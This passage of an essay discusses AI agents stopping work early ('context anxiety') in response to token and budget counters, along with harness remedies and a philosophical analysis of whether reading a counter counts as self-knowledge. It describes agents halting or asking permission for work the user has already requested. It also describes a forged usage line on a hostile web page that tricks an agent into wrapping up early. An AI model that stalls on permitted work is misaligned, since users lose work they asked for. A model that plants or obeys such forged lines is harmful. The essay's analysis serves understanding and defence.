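Fable 5 can also stop early in a way that has no obvious connection with a budget. Deep into a long session, it sometimes announces its next step without taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. Developers use a different remedy for this, a prompt that opens by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, which describes the same problem in the next version, that opening statement produces much of the prompt's effect. An agent that stops to ask a question may be expecting a reply, so an early stop in a long session isn't necessarily a sign of context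 anxiety.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also added the sentence "Do not stop because the context or session is long" to the prompt. The corresponding prompt for Fable 5 doesn't have it. Anthropic may have seen the behaviour again or may just have been cautious. The guide for Fable 5.1 no longer has a separate warning about countdowns.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no section on early stopping and claims that the model's reasoning and tool use remain consistent throughout its one-million-token window. That would rule out a general decline in Opus 5 as the context fills, but Anthropic publishes no measurements with the claim. Early stopping hasn't disappeared from the newer models. Anthropic's overview of its prompting guides lists finishing long tasks as a topic for Fable 5.2 and early stopping with long agent prompts as a topic for Haiku 5.5.

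Cognition has also changed its emphasis. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, a Cognition employee says the biggest improvement in Fable 5 is how long it can work by itself. The story is promotional, but the praise comes from the company that first complained about context anxiety.

### When a counter helps and when it harms

Whether a counter causes early stopping or prevents it probably depends on how much it shows remaining. A high figure can keep an agent working when it would otherwise stop too soon, as the tracker may have done in Liu and colleagues' web searches. A low figure encourages an agent to wrap up, which is useful when the run will end at zero, as it did in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, but harmful when the harness will compact the context and let the work continue.

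Anthropic offers task budgets for Fable 5, with a countdown meant to make the model finish as the number falls, but advises against showing the same model how much context it has left. This advice is consistent because task budgets are for limiting spending, whereas developers whose harness compacts the context want the whole task done. But a developer who sets a task budget only to prevent runaway costs may find that the model also cuts its work short. Basing the budget on the most expensive past tasks, as Anthropic suggests, reduces that risk because the countdown then rarely gets low.

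A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers would save an agent's session mid-task at 150,000 tokens and restart it many times, changing only the usage line. The line would be accurate in some copies and missing, too low or too high in others. Since the rest of the text would be identical, any difference in stopping would come from the line. Repeating this at 50,000 tokens would show how much the effect depends on the session's length. To find out which stops were premature, they would let some of the stopped copies continue and see whether they finished within the remaining context. None of the companies has published such a test.

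### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends mainly on what happens when the context is full. If the harness compacts the context, the developer can truthfully tell the agent that work will continue afterwards, and Cognition's experience suggests repeating this near the end of the prompt. The reassurance Anthropic proposes for Fable 5 also suits a harness that compacts, but not one that doesn't.

Hiding the counter, or showing a much larger window, removes the low reading. But the agent also gets no warning that compaction is coming, so the harness has to save the important details itself, as Devin's memory system did. Neither method suits an agent that has to decide when to open a fresh window, such as Codex in its experimental mode.

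For very long tasks, Anthropic also suggests encouraging the agent to use its entire context while warning it not to run out with a lot of uncommitted work, meaning changes it hasn't yet saved to the project's history. This guards against both kinds of error. An agent that saves each finished part can keep working when little context remains without risking much.

Context resets add more overhead than the other remedies, but they work even if the agent distrusts reassurances, and they also reduce the general decline in performance as the context fills. Anthropic now suggests considering a fresh context instead of compaction for its latest models, because they are good at working out a project's state from its files. Its reason for resets with Sonnet 4.5 was different.

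When the agent tries to stop, the harness can also check its to-do list and send a message to continue if items remain and the log shows enough context left. Anthropic reports that a plain "continue" is enough when Fable 5 announces a step without taking it. The harness should still let the agent stop if it reports that the remaining items are impossible, or it will push the agent to keep working on a hopeless task.

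## Whether a displayed counter is self-knowledge

An agent that reads "165,000 tokens remaining" in its context has learned something about its own run. Whether this is self-knowledge depends partly on what the word means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), philosophers normally use it for knowledge of one's own sensations, thoughts, beliefs and other mental states. In a wider sense, it covers anything people know about themselves, such as their weight. Reading a counter can give an agent self-knowledge in the wider sense, but it isn't introspection.

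The argument for the wider claim has four premises:

1. The counter states a fact about the agent.
2. The source of the figure is reliable.
3. The agent takes the fact to be about itself.
4. The fact guides what the agent does.

### What the figure is about

The amount of context used is the easiest case, because it is a state of the agent at a given moment and can affect how well the agent works. But it isn't a thought or a sensation, so it is more like a person's weight than their beliefs.

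A dollar allowance depends on what someone permits. If the operator raises the limit from $5 to $10 while the agent waits for a test, the remaining allowance goes up by $5, although nothing in the agent has changed. An agent that knows its allowance still knows something about its own situation, just as a customer who knows their credit limit does, even though the bank decides it. This is self-knowledge only in the wider sense, since the customer can't learn the limit by introspection.

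The word "agent" can also be ambiguous. A single model may serve thousands of runs at once, each with its own context, so no usage line describes the model as a whole. Treating a counter as self-knowledge makes sense if "the agent" means one run. Even then, a shared budget such as the one in Codex describes a group of agents.

### Forged and inflated counters

An agent with 120,000 tokens left might open a web page containing a fake usage line showing 5,000 remaining. If the agent believes the line, its belief is false, so it isn't knowledge. If the agent had 5,000 tokens left, its belief would be true, but only by luck, because whoever wrote the page knew nothing about the run. On most accounts of knowledge, a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge either.

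An agent that reads a genuine usage line but couldn't have told it from a fake is harder to judge. The likelihood of forgery matters more than the mere possibility. If the possibility alone ruled out knowledge, nobody could learn the time from a station clock that a prankster might have changed. An agent that works only on its operator's files can usually trust its usage lines, but one that reads hostile web pages can't, unless the harness removes lookalike lines or the agent can check the figure with a usage tool.

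An operator may also overstate the allowance on purpose. Suppose the harness will end a run at $5, but the operator tells the agent it has $50 because the agent takes fewer shortcuts when the figure is high. The agent may do better work, but it doesn't know its allowance, so better behaviour isn't evidence that a counter has given it knowledge. If the task needs $8, the run will also end partway through a plan that looked affordable. Cognition's one-million-token setting was a milder case because the large window was real.

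An operator can misstate an agent's allowance if the harness enforces a lower limit than the counter shows, because the enforced limit determines what the agent can spend. If the limit is purely advisory, the operator can't misstate it, because writing "$50" grants $50. For example, nothing enforces an Anthropic task budget, so the number the developer sends is the budget.

### Taking the figure to be one's own

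In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. Perry eventually realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and checked his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

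An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry calls the "I" in his belief "I am making a mess" essential because, without it, the belief would not explain why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain this only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

An agent can make the same kind of mistake with a counter. Suppose a parent agent has used 190,000 of its 200,000 tokens and starts a subagent, pasting its own latest usage line into the instructions. The subagent has a new context window with only 6,000 tokens in it. The line is accurate and comes from a reliable source, but it is about the parent. A subagent that takes the line to be about itself may rush its work even though almost all of its window is free. One that reads it correctly learns that it should keep its report short. Changing the line to "You have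 10,000 tokens left" wouldn't prevent the mistake, because "you" then seems to refer to whichever agent is reading.

An agent can also mistake its own counter for another agent's. Perry imagines seeing himself in a mirror and taking the reflection for another shopper. He would correctly believe "he is making a mess" and would speed up to catch him. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know it is agent 7 might read a dashboard that lists the usage of ten agents by number. It could correctly conclude that agent 7 is almost out of context and offer to take over agent 7's work.

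Handoffs cause a related problem. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, describes a soldier who performs heroic deeds and then gets amnesia. He could later read about the battle and admire the hero without realising that he was the hero. A new agent may make the opposite mistake after a context reset if it reads "I have used 190,000 tokens" in the handoff and takes the figure as its own, although the "I" referred to the previous agent.

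Agents need beliefs about "now" as well as about "I". In another of Perry's examples, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office at noon until he realises that it is starting now. An agent whose instructions give a deadline of 14:00 is in the same position until it checks a clock. Similarly, a usage line is useful only if the agent knows whether it is still current.

Perry's solution doesn't depend on an inner self, which matters if one doubts that a language model can believe anything about itself. He separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it, and he classifies these states partly by what people in them tend to do. For example, shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" tend to look in their own carts. Researchers could test agents this way by labelling the same low figure as the agent's own in some runs and as another agent's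 in others. If the agent wraps up early in both cases, it is reacting to a low number and not to a fact about itself.

*Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* names Cappelen and Dever among the philosophers who deny that there are essential indexicals. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some in the sense he meant. The argument about counters doesn't depend on who is right, because under any theory of "I" the agent has to connect the figure with its own run before it can use the figure to pace its work.

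### Repeating a number and using it

An agent may be able to repeat a number and still ignore it. In Wu and colleagues' study, models went over budget even when the prompt stated how many searches remained.

This doesn't prove that they lacked the knowledge, since people can know their bank balance and overspend. But someone who overspends usually still takes the balance into account in some decisions, such as which card to use. If changing the figure would change only what the agent says when asked about it, the agent is just quoting it. The premise should therefore require that the figure can affect the agent's decisions, but not that the decisions are good. An agent that panics at "5,000 tokens remaining" still uses the counter, though badly.

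Influence on behaviour isn't enough for knowledge either. A short script could end every run at 1,000 remaining tokens, and nobody would say the script knows anything about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar point about a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal measurement passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring its own state in the way people mean by introspection. Unlike the script, an agent can combine the token count with other information. It might postpone a large edit because the test and the handoff must also fit in the remaining 12,000 tokens, or go ahead because it learns that the harness will compact the context.

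### What anyone could read

The main objection to the argument is that real self-knowledge is first-personal, whereas anyone with the transcript can read the counter. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that closely resembles reading a counter. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, but hasn't introspected.

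Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Reading a counter doesn't meet this definition, because an outsider can read the same line just as reliably with no more computation.

The best reply is that reading a counter isn't introspection, but not all knowledge of oneself has to be introspective. People learn their weight from scales, their age from their parents or a birth certificate, and their bank balance from the bank. A patient who reads the scales learns their own weight, even though a nurse could read the same scales equally well.

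Keeping a figure private doesn't make reading it introspection. Only the model is shown the countdown of an Anthropic task budget, but Anthropic's server calculated the figure and can access it just as easily. The hidden time signal in *ChronoState* doesn't appear in the transcript either, but it comes from an ordinary clock.

People and agents can learn about themselves in at least three ways:

| Route | A person | An agent |
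|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Noticing that you are hungry | Reporting an internal state directly, if models can do this |
| Inference | Concluding from your mistakes that you are tired | Counting the tool calls in its context |
| Testimony | Believing a doctor about your health | Believing an operator about its allowance |

A displayed counter combines two kinds of information. The amount used is like an instrument reading, while the limit is closer to testimony because it conveys someone's decision.

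Testimony can even concern a person's own mind. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example of a false belief about one's own attitudes, Kate believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she resents her mother. If he had been right, and Kate had good reason to trust him, she could have learned about her resentment from him. Most philosophers still think that people have a special way of knowing their own mental states that others can't use. Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, thought that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree, since people are always present to observe their own behaviour. An agent doesn't reliably have even this advantage, because compaction can remove the record of what it did.

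### Counters and Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that information outside the head can be part of a mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. They argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

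They list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. A counter has some of them:

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Usage line in an agent's context |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Varies, since some models ignore budgets and timestamps |
| He can get the information easily | Yes, unless compaction removes the line |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | Probably, if the agent trusts the source |
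| He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | No, because the harness wrote it |

Clark and Chalmers aren't sure whether a person must have consciously accepted information in the past for it to count as a belief. If so, a status note written by the agent is closer to Otto's notebook than a counter is, leaving aside whether a model accepts anything consciously.

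The argument about Otto is controversial. Gertler separates the claim that processing outside the brain can be part of a mind from the claim that particular beliefs can be outside the brain. The second claim is the one that matters for counters, and Gertler considers it more contentious.

Critics object that someone could take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers answer that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Critics also object that Otto has to perceive his notebook, while Inga can introspect. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto's mind, which is the point in dispute.

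Other critics argue that brain states have meaning in themselves, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people interpret them. This contrast is hard to apply to a language model, which takes in the usage line and its own earlier reasoning in the same form, as text in its context. But being in the context isn't enough to make something the agent's belief, since the context can also contain text from a hostile web page, which the agent may not believe. The agent also has to trust the text and use it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook, a case like the forged counter, but they don't give a definite answer.

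Even if a usage line counts as one of the agent's beliefs, the objection about first-personal knowledge remains. The extended-mind argument treats Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but anyone who picks it up can read the address, so the argument doesn't show that Otto has privileged access to it.

### Whether a self-estimate is more introspective

A self-estimate may be no more introspective than a counter reading, even though the agent produces it. An agent can estimate its resource use by counting tool calls or judging the length of the text, and another model could do the same from the transcript. In *AgentTime*, a model given only a rebuilt transcript judged elapsed time about as well as the agent that had done the work.

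Song and colleagues show that inference can easily be mistaken for introspection. They asked four models to write a sentence and then report whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

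To estimate how much more of a resource it will need, an agent often has to look outward. Some philosophers hold that people find out what they believe in this way. When asked whether they think there will be a war, people consider the state of the world rather than their own minds. Similarly, an agent that wants to know how much work is left should look at the code and the failing tests.

But how much more an agent will need also depends on its own decisions. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agentialist views, people know their intentions because they form them, not because they observe them. An agent that decides to run two more tests and then stop doesn't have to predict that part of its behaviour from past runs, as an outside forecaster does. It may still misjudge how many tokens the tests will take, or fail to keep to its plan.

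### The privileged-access test

Researchers can test for more direct self-knowledge by checking whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model given the same evidence can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this by asking models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, then ran the prompt separately to check. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

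They first trained each model on about 30,000 facts about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, the share of correct predictions was as follows:

| Model being predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had an advantage in predicting itself, so the result can't simply be due to one model being more capable. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without giving it any new facts about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

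The advantage didn't extend to everything the researchers tried. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after the question "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time. Most models also predicted the length of their own responses no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Response length is the property closest to token use, but the predictions were too poor for the researchers to test for an advantage.

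Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating the beginning of its answer and then working out the property it was asked about. This would explain why it can predict one character of its answer but not the length of a story. It would also make long agent tasks very hard to predict, because a model can't simulate hundreds of steps this way, or the results of tests that haven't run.

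### Results since *Looking Inward*

Later studies have often failed to find that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. They tested this on 21 open-weight models, including pairs that differed only in their random starting point. They compared each model's answers to questions about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from similarity alone. These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't directly contradict *Looking Inward*.

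*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is a closer replication of *Looking Inward*. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both are much smaller than the models that showed the clearest advantage at predicting themselves in *Looking Inward*, so larger models might still differ.

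Even a real advantage in self-prediction wouldn't settle whether a model introspects. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model predicts itself better than other models predict it because it has access to its own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing. Singh and colleagues likewise argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. A model that simulates its answer uses its internal states, as it does in every task, but it needn't represent them as its own. Of two reviews from autumn 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

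The outside forecaster in *TokenCast* had learned from past runs that the agents hadn't seen, so its success doesn't rule out privileged access. A fair test would train an agent and a similar second model on the same records of the agent's past runs. Both would then read the same unfinished transcript and predict how many more tokens the agent would use. If agents consistently predicted their own use better than the second model did, they would seem to have information that the transcript doesn't contain. The transcript could include a counter without spoiling the test, because both models could read it.
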